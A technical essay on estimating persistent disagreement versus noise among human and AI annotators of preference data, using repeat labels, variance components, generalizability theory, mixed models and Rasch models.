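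| Population | Single forced choices | The same person asked twice | Answers when "neither" is an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% A, 50% B | Same answer half the time | 50% A, 50% B |
| Two equal camps | 50% A, 50% B | Always the same answer | 50% A, 50% B |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% A, 50% B | Same answer half the time | 100% neither |

Both repeat labels and a "neither" option are needed to distinguish the two camps, waverers, and people without a preference. Repeat labels identify only the camps, and the "neither" option then separates people without a preference from waverers.

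Saravanan and colleagues prove that single forced choices determine μ and nothing else. For a given μ, the other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For a 60–40 split, μ is 0.2, so α can be anything up to 0.8 and τ anything up to 0.96. When α is 0.8, four people in five choose by coin toss and the fifth always chooses A. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't narrow these ranges. If two populations have the same μ, any procedure that uses single forced choices to tell them apart will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time.

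All this assumes that people without a preference choose at random, which is the most favourable case for forced choices. Suppose instead that 40% of people prefer neither response and pick whichever comes first, while the rest split evenly between A and B. If A always comes first, it gets 70% of the votes, and even the average preference is wrong. Randomizing the order fixes this, but it doesn't help if people without a preference tend to pick the longer response, because a response is the same length in either position.

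### The gap between two disagreement rates

Repeats reveal persistent disagreement through a simple piece of algebra. Code each forced choice as +1 or −1 and multiply two labels of the same item together. The product is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

$$\Pr(\text{differ}) = \frac{1-\mathrm{E}[\text{product}]}{2}$$

If the labels come from two people drawn at random, they are independent and each has mean μ, so the expected product is μ². If both come from one person with personal average *m*, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the expected product is *m*². Averaged over people, *m*² equals μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean square minus the squared mean. The two disagreement rates are therefore

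$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

So persistent disagreement is twice the amount by which people disagree with each other more than with themselves. In the example of the father, two random people disagree 48% of the time. Waverers also disagree with themselves 48% of the time, so τ is zero. Members of a camp never do, so τ is 0.96. (This is four times the 0.24 that the earlier 0/1 coding gave, since the two codes are now twice as far apart.)

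Now suppose that different people disagree on 38% of occasions and the same person contradicts their own earlier label on 20%. Persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.38 − 0.20) = 0.36, and occasion variance is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. Since the square of a +1 or −1 label is always 1, the remaining 0.24 is the shared part, μ², which corresponds to a split of about 75 to 25. Persistent disagreement makes up 0.36/0.76, or 47%, of the variance between single labels of this item.

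The 0.40 may still not come from wavering. People who prefer neither response and toss a coin each time also contradict themselves, and under the two inequalities above they could account for all of the 0.40, with α anywhere between zero and 0.40. An AI judge that always picks A would have removed indecision if people were wavering, but a widespread view that the responses are equally good if they were tossing coins.

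A developer can get all three quantities by offering "neither" on the repeated items as well. The developer then squares the difference between the two labels' codes, which gives 1 for a move from A to "neither" and 4 for a move from A to B. Counting disagreements would treat these two changes as equal. τ is again half the gap between the average squared difference for labels from different people and the average for repeated labels from the same person. Offering "neither" on the repeated items also shows whether some people consistently choose it more often than others, and whether those people lean towards A or B when they choose between the two.

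A single "neither" button still combines people who see no difference with people who see a big difference but can't weigh it. Saravanan and colleagues show that the share of each group can be recovered only if the two groups can give separate answers. "About equally good" and "I can't weigh these against each other" should therefore be different options, so that a judge who is torn over telling the father doesn't have to record a tie. Harvey and colleagues recommend a further option for items that nobody could label from the information given.

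### From the estimates to a decision

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule with three actions. If α is above a threshold, the developer should *query*, meaning collect richer feedback or leave the item undecided. If α is low and τ is above its own threshold, the developer should *personalize*. If both are low, the developer should *denoise*, meaning treat the disagreement as error and average it away. The rule checks α first because a developer shouldn't average or personalize when many people had no preference.

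They tested the rule on 360 simulated items, 120 for each action, with both thresholds at 0.15. The items to denoise had τ and α of 0.02, and the other two groups had 0.35 for one and 0.02 for the other. All three groups had the same set of average preferences, so single forced choices carried no information about the right action. Each item had 512 forced choices and between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and labels with a "neither" option. With repeats alone, the rule found the items to personalize but misclassified those to query. With the "neither" option alone, it found the items to query but couldn't separate the other two groups. It reliably identified all three groups only when it had both. Because the simulated judges followed the model's assumptions exactly, the test confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about people.

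A high τ is also not enough to justify personalizing. In the pharmacist example, only one judge in five spots the dangerous advice, and τ is 0.64. Following the rule would mean personalizing, and most users would get the dangerous answer. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ may reflect different readings of the task as well as different values. The rule is better used to choose items for closer review. When τ is high, someone should read the responses and ask the judges for their reasons.

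Their guarantee for the rule also needs a lot of data. To choose the right action for all *Q* items with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to collect, for each item,

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

repeat pairs, where Γ is the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. With a margin of 0.1, one item and a 5% chance of error, that comes to about 15,300 pairs, along with 61,300 single forced choices and 960 labels with the "neither" option. The bound is cautious, since it covers every possible distribution of labels and requires estimates twice as precise as the decision needs. For the invented item above, if its average preference were already known, a standard normal approximation gives about 250 repeat pairs for an error of at most 0.1 in 95% of samples. Even so, hardly any developer will ask 250 people twice about one prompt.

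In practice, developers therefore pool repeats across items. A thousand repeats spread over several hundred items give a usable estimate of the average τ, but not of τ for any single item. An average of 0.36 could mean moderate persistent disagreement on every item, or none on half the items and 0.72 on the rest. To find out which, a developer can pool within groups of items chosen before seeing the labels, such as medical advice, creative writing and requests that a model might refuse.

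Pooling doesn't remove bias, however. The simplest estimate of τ subtracts the square of the observed average from the mean product of the repeat pairs. The square of a noisy average is too large on average, so the estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/*n*, where *n* is the number of single labels for the item. With 512 labels the error is negligible. With five labels on the invented item it is 0.15, so an estimate of 0.36 falls to 0.21 on average, however many similar items are pooled. Saravanan and colleagues remove the bias by replacing the squared average $\hat\mu^2$ with $(n\hat\mu^2-1)/(n-1)$. This is equivalent to computing the different-person rate only from pairs of labels from different people. For the five labels in the father example, 6 of the 10 such pairs disagree.

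### A protocol for collecting the labels

A workable design might have 50 people each judge the same 200 pairs of responses and then judge 20 of them again. The repeats add 10% more judgments, and if each person gets a different random 20, about five people repeat each pair. If people disagree with themselves 20% of the time, the 1,000 repeats would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points and τ to within about 0.05. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because repeats from one person aren't independent and the disagreement rate between different people is also an estimate. At two minutes per pair, each person works for about seven hours, so the work should be split into several sessions.

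A developer with a much larger dataset can run this design on a sample of it. Ghafouri and colleagues also think a small repeated subset can be informative, though they don't say how small it can be. The sample should be random. If people repeat only the hard items, the same-person rate describes hard items while the different-person rate describes all items, so the two rates can't be meaningfully compared.

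Repeated labels give τ even when every item has its own judges, but they don't show whether the same people keep taking the same side. That requires a crossed design, in which everyone labels the same items. The developer can then separate a person's general tendency from their leanings on particular items and see, for example, whether the people who want caution about medicine also want it about law. If 200 items are too many for one person, the developer can split them into blocks and have everyone in a group label the same block.

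Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *RobotEQ 3.0*. For each of 1,800 scenes, ten people chose what a robot should do from five candidate actions, picking several if they liked them equally. Each person did 20 scenes twice, with the repeats unmarked, and filled in a 78-item questionnaire on personality, background and trust in robots. The dataset can be used to measure how differently these ten people choose, but not to estimate persistent disagreement in any wider population, because the researchers picked them from twenty volunteers for having the most divergent questionnaire responses. The researchers also used the repeats to give consistent people more weight in the benchmark scores. Twenty repeats are few for that purpose, because someone who truly repeats 80% of their choices could easily score anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

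**The order of the responses should be randomized again on every repeat.** Many labelling tools may randomize the order once for each person and then keep it. People who always click on the left would then choose A every time if A was on their left and B every time if B was, so they would look like two camps that firmly disagree. If the tool draws a new order for each repeat, the same people contradict themselves half the time, and their habit counts as occasion noise. Qiu and colleagues reversed the order on every repeat, but a random order is more informative because the developer can compare how often people repeat their choice when the order stays the same and when it is reversed.

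Equal overall win rates for A and B don't rule out position bias in individual raters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no general tendency to choose the first or the second response (p = 0.59), but that result would also appear if some people favoured the first and others the second. A few pairs of identical responses can test each person directly. Qiu and colleagues included such pairs to catch inattentive raters, and in a preference task they would also show position bias if someone kept choosing the left-hand copy.

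**Developers should choose the delay between repeats deliberately.** According to Harvey and colleagues, there is no accepted rule on how long to wait. After a short delay, people may remember their answers and will often be in the same mood, while after a long one they may have changed their minds. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. Both readings went through much the same sequence of functions, shifted by one step, so the changes weren't random. One reader proves little about people in general, but the case shows that a gap of months can capture a shift in interpretation as well as noise. For preference labels, a sensible compromise is to schedule most repeats one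 or two weeks later and a smaller number the next day, so that the developer can see whether the delay matters.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that asking people to relabel items takes time and money and can make them more careless, more distracted and more likely to relax their standards when tired. Spreading the repeats across sessions, rather than putting them all at the end, keeps fatigue from being mistaken for ambivalence.

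**The dataset should record who gave each label, and some background on each judge.** Two labels can be counted as a repeat only if the dataset shows that the same person gave both, so each judge needs a code that stays the same across sessions. The dataset should also include the time, session, order of the responses and version of the instructions. Background questions can show whether lasting differences between judges are related to profession, religion or experience with the topic. They can't replace repeat labels, though. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were.

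The record should also help establish that a person gave the label. Harvey and colleagues count AI-generated labels as an identity problem when a task is meant to collect human preferences, however sensible the labels look. Paid judges who pass the work to the same chatbot would agree with each other and with themselves, so both disagreement rates would be too low. Shvets suggests treating unusual stability as a warning sign, because the human expert's labels shifted between readings in a way the models' labels didn't. Stability alone would be an unfair test, because some people have firm views.

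### When a repeat is not a fresh draw

The identity for τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same tendencies. If people remember their first answer, it can influence their second, and learning or a real change of mind alters the tendencies themselves.

People who remember what they chose may choose it again to be consistent or to save effort. Suppose people in the invented example copy their earlier answer on a quarter of the repeats. The same-person disagreement rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and estimated persistent disagreement rises from 0.36 to 0.46. If waverers all remembered and repeated their first answers, they would look like two camps. Remembered answers therefore bias the results toward the conclusion that an AI judge has removed lasting differences between people.

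How much memory matters probably depends on the item. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, found that people who chose between the same two hypothetical profiles moments apart picked the same one only about 75% of the time, so memory didn't guarantee consistent answers. But those profiles are lists of attributes, such as a candidate's party and experience, and are easier to forget than a question about a dying father. If people copy their earlier answers from memory, agreement should be higher after one day than after two weeks, and they should answer repeated items very quickly. Asking people whether they remember is less useful. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, note that about a quarter of respondents change their answers even when they don't remember the first question, and report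 in the appendix that self-reported memory of the question doesn't affect how accurate recall is.

Learning usually moves many people in the same direction. After a hundred items, judges may have become better at spotting invented facts or less patient with long answers. Suppose everyone wavers, and practice raises everyone's probability of choosing A from 50% in the first round to 70% in the second. People then disagree with themselves half the time, but two different people in the second round disagree only 42% of the time. Using that figure would give τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.50) = −0.16, which is impossible for a variance. Comparing one person's first-round label with another person's second-round label avoids this problem. Their disagreement rate is also 50%, so τ is correctly estimated as zero. This comparison removes the effect of a shared shift, but if some people learn more than others,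 the difference still counts as occasion noise.

If the judges' labels all shift in the same direction between rounds, a developer can look for the cause by adding a few new judges to the second round. If the new judges' labels resemble the returning judges' first-round labels, practice probably caused the shift. If they resemble the returning judges' second-round labels, the cause is probably something outside the study, such as the news.

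A person's labels can also differ because they really changed their mind, and two labels aren't enough to tell this from a passing lapse. A third, collected on another occasion, helps. If people have stable tendencies and the rest is occasion noise, any two of a person's labels differ equally often, say 20% of the time. If instead 20% of people reverse a firm view between one session and the next, consecutive labels still differ 20% of the time, but the first and third differ 32% of the time. Fading memory produces a similar pattern, though, because people recall their latest answer better than earlier ones.

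Rewording some of the repeated prompts can help show how much people's agreement with themselves depends on memory, because a disguised repeat is harder to recognize. If people agree with themselves as often on disguised repeats as on exact ones the next day, memory explains little of that agreement. But the new wording can itself change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who rated the harm of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and a differently worded version of the same request at 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. So disguised repeats should supplement exact ones, and the two kinds should be averaged separately.

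When a judge's label has changed, the developer can also show the judge both labels and ask which one they stand by and why. The same pair of labels can come from a judge who calls the first a slip, one who has since read about how patients react to a diagnosis, or one who still finds the choice painful. The developer can use the judge's reasons to tell these cases apart, provided they ask only after the last session, so that the question doesn't influence the repeat labels.

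## Estimating the variance components

With repeat labels, a developer can estimate the variance components from a few averages. The easiest case is a complete table, in which every judge labels every item the same number of times. In an invented example, 10 people each rate the same 200 responses (the items) for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then rate them all again two weeks later, for a total of 4,000 labels. The true components are 0.50 for items, 0.10 for judges, 0.30 for the item-by-judge interaction and 0.40 for occasion noise.

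### From mean squares to components

Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the numbers of items and judges, and $n_r$ the number of times each judge labels each item. The calculation needs the overall mean, a mean for each item, a mean for each judge, and a mean for each cell, which holds one judge's labels of one item. A mean square adds up squared deviations and divides by the degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that can vary independently:

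$$MS_i = \frac{n_j n_r \sum_i (\bar X_i - \bar X)^2}{n_i - 1} \qquad\qquad MS_j = \frac{n_i n_r \sum_j (\bar X_j - \bar X)^2}{n_j - 1}$$

$$MS_{ij} = \frac{n_r \sum_{i,j} (\bar X_{ij} - \bar X_i - \bar X_j + \bar X)^2}{(n_i - 1)(n_j - 1)} \qquad\qquad MS_e = \frac{\sum_{i,j,r} (X_{ijr} - \bar X_{ij})^2}{n_i n_j (n_r - 1)}$$

The residual mean square is calculated from differences among a judge's repeated labels of the same item, so it contains only occasion noise, σ²ₑ. The other mean squares contain noise as well as the component of interest. A cell mean has noise variance σ²ₑ/$n_r$ in addition to the interaction variance σ²ᵢⱼ, and multiplying their sum by $n_r$ gives an expected interaction mean square of σ²ₑ + $n_r$σ²ᵢⱼ. The item means have variance σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵢⱼ/$n_j$ + σ²ₑ/($n_j n_r$), and multiplying this by $n_j n_r$ gives the expected item mean square. Differences in the judges' severity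 don't affect this variance, because the same judges rate every item. The expected judge mean square is derived the same way, with the roles of items and judges swapped.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | In the example | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 199 | σ²ₑ + $n_r$σ²ᵢⱼ + $n_j n_r$σ²ᵢ | 11.00 | (11.00 − 1.00)/20 = 0.50 |
| Judges | 9 | σ²ₑ + $n_r$σ²ᵢⱼ + $n_i n_r$σ²ⱼ | 41.00 | (41.00 − 1.00)/400 = 0.10 |
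| Interaction | 1,791 | σ²ₑ + $n_r$σ²ᵢⱼ | 1.00 | (1.00 − 0.40)/2 = 0.30 |
| Residual | 2,000 | σ²ₑ | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With real labels, the developer computes the four mean squares and does the subtractions in the last column. The estimates will scatter around the true values. Brennan notes that the model behind this procedure requires the effects to be uncorrelated but does not require them to be normally distributed.

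If everyone's second session could differ from the first, for example because the instructions changed, occasions become a crossed facet and the model has seven components. The residual is then the three-way mean square, and the item component needs two subtractions and a correction for having removed the noise twice:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{ij} = \frac{MS_{ij} - MS_{ijo}}{n_o} \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma^2_i = \frac{MS_i - MS_{ij} - MS_{io} + MS_{ijo}}{n_j n_o}$$

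*Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) provides real data for checking the arithmetic. Two raters scored 419 Norwegian pupils' texts on eight scales, which take the place of occasions. The mean squares are 9.62 for texts, 0.41 for texts by raters, 0.47 for texts by scales and 0.15 for the residual, so the variance component for texts is (9.62 − 0.41 − 0.47 + 0.15)/16 = 0.56.

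When each judge labels each item only once, there is no residual row, and the interaction mean square estimates the sum of the interaction and noise variances, 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

### Predicting how other designs would perform

A D study puts the estimated components into the generalizability coefficient for some other design. If *n* people each label an item *m* times, the coefficient for ranking items is

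$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{nm}}$$

More people reduce both error terms, while more labels from the same people reduce only the noise.

| Design | Labels per item | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 1 | 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.40) | 0.42 |
| One person, five times | 5 | 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.08) | 0.57 |
| Five people, once each | 5 | 0.50/(0.50 + 0.06 + 0.08) | 0.78 |
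| Five people, twice each | 10 | 0.50/(0.50 + 0.06 + 0.04) | 0.83 |
| Ten people, once each | 10 | 0.50/(0.50 + 0.03 + 0.04) | 0.88 |

The coefficient can't rise above 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30), or about 0.63, however often one person repeats the task, because repetition doesn't average out that person's leanings.

The Spearman–Brown formula, the classical rule for predicting the reliability of a longer test, treats all error as if it averages out with more labels. It turns a reliability of 0.42 for one label into 0.78 for five, no matter who gives them. Brennan shows the same mistake in a school science assessment where pupils did five practical tasks. With one rater the coefficient was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 with two, but the actual figure was 0.72, because most of the error came from pupils doing well on some tasks and badly on others, and adding a rater doesn't reduce that error.

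A developer who has only the merged figure of 0.70 can correctly predict the coefficient for five people, because averaging over more people shrinks persistent disagreement and noise by the same factor. But the coefficient for one person labelling five times could be anywhere from 0.42, if the 0.70 is all persistent disagreement, to 0.78, if it is all noise.

Reaching a target of 0.90 takes 13 people per item, and reaching 0.95 takes 27. Brennan notes that, in general, going from 0.50 to 0.55 requires 22% more observations, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 requires 111% more.

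These coefficients leave out the judge component because every judge rates the same items, so a severe judge lowers all the items' scores equally. In most crowdsourced datasets each item has its own judges, and an item can score badly because its judges happened to be severe. The judge variance of 0.10 then counts as error, and the coefficient for five people falls from 0.78 to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.80/5) = 0.76. The same correction applies when a developer keeps only responses with an average rating above 4, since fewer responses would pass with a severe panel. Generalizability theorists call the corrected coefficient the index of dependability.

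If the developer wants to know how one person differs from others, the judge component and the interaction count as signal. A single label then has a coefficient of (0.10 + 0.30)/(0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40) = 0.50, and the average of five labels from the same person has a coefficient of 0.40/0.48 = 0.83.

Correlations provide a quick check on these estimates. Across items, two different people's ratings should correlate at 0.50/1.20 = 0.42, and one person's first and second ratings at 0.80/1.20 = 0.67. The gap of 0.25, multiplied by the total variance of 1.20, equals the interaction variance of 0.30. This gap is the equivalent, for ratings, of the gap between disagreement rates for binary labels.

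### When cells are missing

Few datasets fill the whole table. When different items have different judges, the expected mean squares above no longer hold, because each item's mean reflects the severity of a different group. In 1953 the animal breeding researcher Charles Henderson worked out corrected equations for such data, using the butterfat yields of 57 cows. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) goes through his calculation by hand, which requires sixteen coefficients. The estimated variance is −164 for the interaction between herds and sires and 2,950 for error. The paper's commentary then attributes 30% of the variance to the interaction, but that is the error's share. This mistake is easy to make in a table of components, and in a preference dataset it would mislabel noise as persistent disagreement.

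Today a developer would normally fit a mixed model, which describes each label as the overall mean plus random effects for its item, judge and cell, plus a residual. The software looks for the variances under which the observed labels would be most probable. Its usual method, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), allows for the fact that the mean is also an estimate. In R, with the package lme4, the model takes one line:

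`lmer(rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | judge) + (1 | item:judge), data = labels)`

Missing labels do little harm because every pair of labels carries information about the variance components. Two labels of the same item by different judges share only the item effect, so their covariance is σ²ᵢ. Two labels of different items by the same judge have covariance σ²ⱼ. When one judge labels the same item twice, the covariance is the sum of σ²ᵢ, σ²ⱼ and the interaction variance. In a complete table, REML and the mean squares give the same estimates unless the mean squares give a negative one. *Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) is a tutorial on designs with one or two facets.

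This makes it possible to use the smaller protocol described earlier, in which 50 people each judge 200 items once and repeat a random 20. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 cells have two labels, but that is enough to estimate both the interaction and the noise with standard errors of about 0.02, given the example's variance components and assuming normal effects that are independent between cells.

However, no software can separate effects that the study design has combined. If every judge labels only one item, a severe judge looks the same as a judge who dislikes that response, and the variance components of 0.10 and 0.30 can be estimated only as their sum, 0.40. Estimating them separately requires each judge to label several items, with more than one judge labeling each item.

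Why labels are missing also matters. If a labelling tool asks for a third opinion whenever the first two judges disagree, the mixed model can account for this as long as it gets all three labels, because the first two determine whether a third is collected. It can't correct for people who skip the responses they would have rated lowest. Even without such gaps, unbalanced data allow many estimators and offer no clear basis for calling one the best, according to a warning from Brennan that Smith and Kline quote. If two reasonable methods give noticeably different estimates, the dataset probably has too few repeats or too little overlap between judges.

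### An AI panel with a higher coefficient

Now suppose a panel of ten AI judges, each a different model with its own prompt, rates the same 200 responses twice.

| Component | People | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Judges | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Occasion noise | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Coefficient for a single label | 0.42 | 0.82 |

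A single label from the AI panel has a coefficient of 0.70/(0.70 + 0.08 + 0.07) = 0.82, higher than that of five people together. Any interaction and noise that add up to 0.15 would give the same coefficient, so the coefficient alone doesn't show whether the panel reduced interaction, noise or both. The repeated calls in this example separate the two, and show that the interaction is 73% smaller than among people and the noise is 83% smaller.

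The coefficient also doesn't show whether the panel measures what people measure. The item component is the variance of the panel's average verdicts, so it includes anything that all the AI judges share. Suppose the panel's ratings match the average human view, which has a variance of 0.50, except that every AI judge adds a bonus for long responses. If this bonus has a variance of 0.20 across items and is uncorrelated with the human view, the item component is 0.70. If there is no bonus but the panel spreads its ratings about 18% wider than people do, the item component is also 0.70, and the rest of the table is the same in both cases.

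A single AI label has a squared correlation with the average human view of 0.50/0.85 = 0.59 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. The first figure is still higher than the 0.42 for a single human label, but much lower than the panel's coefficient would suggest. Brennan describes a general version of this problem, the reliability–validity paradox, in which standardizing a measurement can make it more repeatable but weaken its relation to what the investigator wanted to know. Distinguishing the two cases requires a study in which people and AI judges label the same items.

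### Choices between two responses

Ratings can be treated as quantities, but a choice between A and B is either 1 or 0. Adding effects together directly could produce a probability above 1, so analysts add them on another scale and use a link function to connect that scale to the probability. The usual choice is the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij}$$

Here *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability that judge *j* picks A on item *i*. The formula has no residual term because the occasion noise comes from randomly drawing each choice, so a judge with a 70% chance of picking A will sometimes pick B. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the variance of the observed choices as the variance of these probabilities plus the average of *P*(1 − *P*), which is the noise.

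So there are two sets of components, one on the latent log-odds scale and one on the observed scale of probabilities, and they can point in different directions. Suppose half the judges have one log-odds of picking A on an item and half have another:

| Log-odds of the two halves | Chance of picking A | Persistent variance, latent | Persistent variance, observed | Occasion noise, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
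| −1 and +1 | 27% and 73% | 1 | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| −2 and +2 | 12% and 88% | 4 | 0.145 | 0.105 |
| +2 and +4 | 88% and 98% | 1 | 0.003 | 0.061 |

The first two rows could describe judges with identical leanings, where those in the second row are twice as steady. Logistic models fix the variance of the latent noise at π²/3, or about 3.29, and scale the other variance components relative to it. If the true noise variance falls to a quarter of its original value, the software keeps it at 3.29 and multiplies the other components by four. An AI panel with the same leanings as a human panel but twice as steady would therefore appear to have four times as much persistent disagreement.

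The observed scale has the same problem. On an evenly split item, the variance of a binary label is always 0.25, so if the noise component falls, the persistent disagreement component must rise by the same amount. A developer therefore can't tell from binary labels whether judges hold firmer views or judge more consistently. A developer who needs to distinguish the two should ask judges how much better the preferred response is, because the noise in those ratings can fall without the disagreement component rising.

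In the first and third rows, the judges differ by the same amount on the latent scale, but on the observed scale the third item has about a twentieth of the first item's persistent variance, because nearly everyone picks A. The observed scale is right for predicting how often labels will match, and the gap between the two disagreement rates estimates persistent variance on that scale without a link function. The latent scale is better for testing whether people differ as much about lopsided items as about close ones.

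The item component also depends on which response is called A. Suppose every judge has an 80% chance of preferring the newer model's response on every item. If A always means the newer model, the probability of preferring A is 0.8 on every item, so the item component and the generalizability coefficient are both zero. If a coin toss decides which response is A, the probability is 0.8 on half the items and 0.2 on the rest. The judges' preferences are the same, but the item component is now 0.3² = 0.09, and the coefficient for a single label is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

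The solution is to measure item variance around indifference, a probability of 0.5, instead of around the observed average. This gives 0.09 under either naming. On the log-odds scale, it means leaving μ out of the model. Naming also determines whether differences in how much people like the newer model count towards the judge component or the interaction, so comparisons between people and AI judges need the same naming in both datasets. Presentation order should have its own term, with a separate value for each judge, to absorb position bias.

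These models are harder to fit to sparse binary data than to ratings. With one or two labels per cell, common approximations can underestimate the variance components. Before trusting the estimates, a developer should simulate labels with known components in the same design and check whether the software recovers them.

### Estimates that mislead

**Negative components.** A variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be when it comes from subtracting one noisy mean square from another. *Lecture 11*, from a Purdue University statistics course, describes an example where three operators measured 20 parts twice with the same gauge. The interaction mean square was 0.71 and the residual mean square was 0.99, so the estimated interaction variance was −0.14. The REML estimate for the same data was zero, with no standard error, and the residual estimate fell to 0.88. In a preference study,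 that zero could easily be mistaken for proof that no persistent disagreement exists. The mean-square method gives a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.10, which better describes what the data can rule out.

A developer who averages estimates over many groups of items should keep the negative ones, because replacing each with zero raises the average. A clearly negative estimate, though, suggests a mistake in the model, such as counting a shift by all the judges between rounds as noise. The Stanford chapter points out that the ordinary reference distribution is wrong for testing whether a component is zero, because zero is the lowest possible value. For a single component, the usual remedy is to halve the p-value.

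With only four or five judges, the estimate of the judge component is imprecise, however many items they label. In the rating example, if judges' severity is normally distributed, a 95% interval around the estimate of 0.10 runs from about 0.05 to 0.34 with ten judges and from 0.03 to 1.42 with four. For the three operators in the Purdue example, the interval runs from 0.002 to 270,781. Estimates of the variance between prompts for one AI judge are also imprecise when there are few prompts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated studies with 210 responses and three wordings of the judge's instructions. The true variance between wordings was 0.175, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183.

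The interaction estimate is more misleading because its standard error looks small. With four judges and 200 items, the standard error is about 0.03, since the calculation treats the 800 cells as independent. But if one judge has unusual tastes, they affect 200 cells at once, and the estimate reflects that judge more than people in general. Re-estimating the components with each judge left out in turn quickly shows whether this has happened.

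With few judges, opposite differences can also cancel across scales. Huebner and colleagues report a rater component of zero for their two raters. But when they analyzed each scale separately, the rater variance on the eighth scale, punctuation, was 0.21, which means the two raters were about two-thirds of a point apart. On other scales, the difference was in the opposite direction.

**Restricted range.** The coefficient depends on how much the items differ, so the same judges look unreliable when the items are close in quality. If a developer kept only responses of similar quality and the item component fell from 0.50 to 0.10, the coefficient for a single human label would drop from 0.42 to about 0.13, even though the people were as consistent as before. Restricted range shows up as a small item component alongside interaction and residual components of ordinary size.

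In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the answer key, which by construction contained no errors. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items beside any such coefficient. People and AI judges should also label the same items, because otherwise a difference between their coefficients may come from the items alone.

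Researchers often report variance components as percentages, which hides changes in the total. In the rating example, persistent disagreement (the interaction) is about a quarter as large for the AI panel as for people, at 0.08 versus 0.30. But its share of the combined interaction and noise is higher for the AI panel, at 0.08/0.15 = 53% versus 0.30/0.70 = 43%, because noise fell by a larger proportion than the interaction did. A reader who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the AI judges disagree more persistently.

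Raw components can mislead as well. If an AI panel compresses all its ratings to half the human spread, each component falls to a quarter of its size, even though the panel ranks items the same way. Dividing the interaction component by the item component corrects for this compression. The ratio is 0.60 for people and 0.11 for the AI panel, so narrower ratings don't fully explain the fall in persistent disagreement in this example. But the item component may include a shared bias, so developers should report the raw components, the totals and this ratio together.

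### When a Rasch model serves better

Everything above treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and treats judges as a sample whose variance is of interest. Sometimes a developer cares more about particular judges and how they use the scale. A many-facet Rasch model suits that purpose. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to hate speech, where judges answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanizes someone. With *i* for the comment, *q* for the question and *j* for the judge, the model is

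$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_q - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and the judge's severity, or reluctance to call something hateful, is α. The threshold τ is how hard it is to move up to answer *k*, and it can differ from step to step. If one judge is equally likely to pick either of two neighbouring answers, a judge one unit more severe picks the higher of the two 27% of the time.

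The model is useful when different judges label different items and the developer needs fair scores, because it adjusts each comment's score for the severity of whoever rated it. It can also place AI judges on a scale set by people. Sachdeva and Boudol added nine language models to a scale based on 11,143 people's labels of 50,070 comments.

A scale built only from the models' answers ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. The models agreed well on some of these questions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for violence), so an analysis of agreement or variance would not have revealed this problem.

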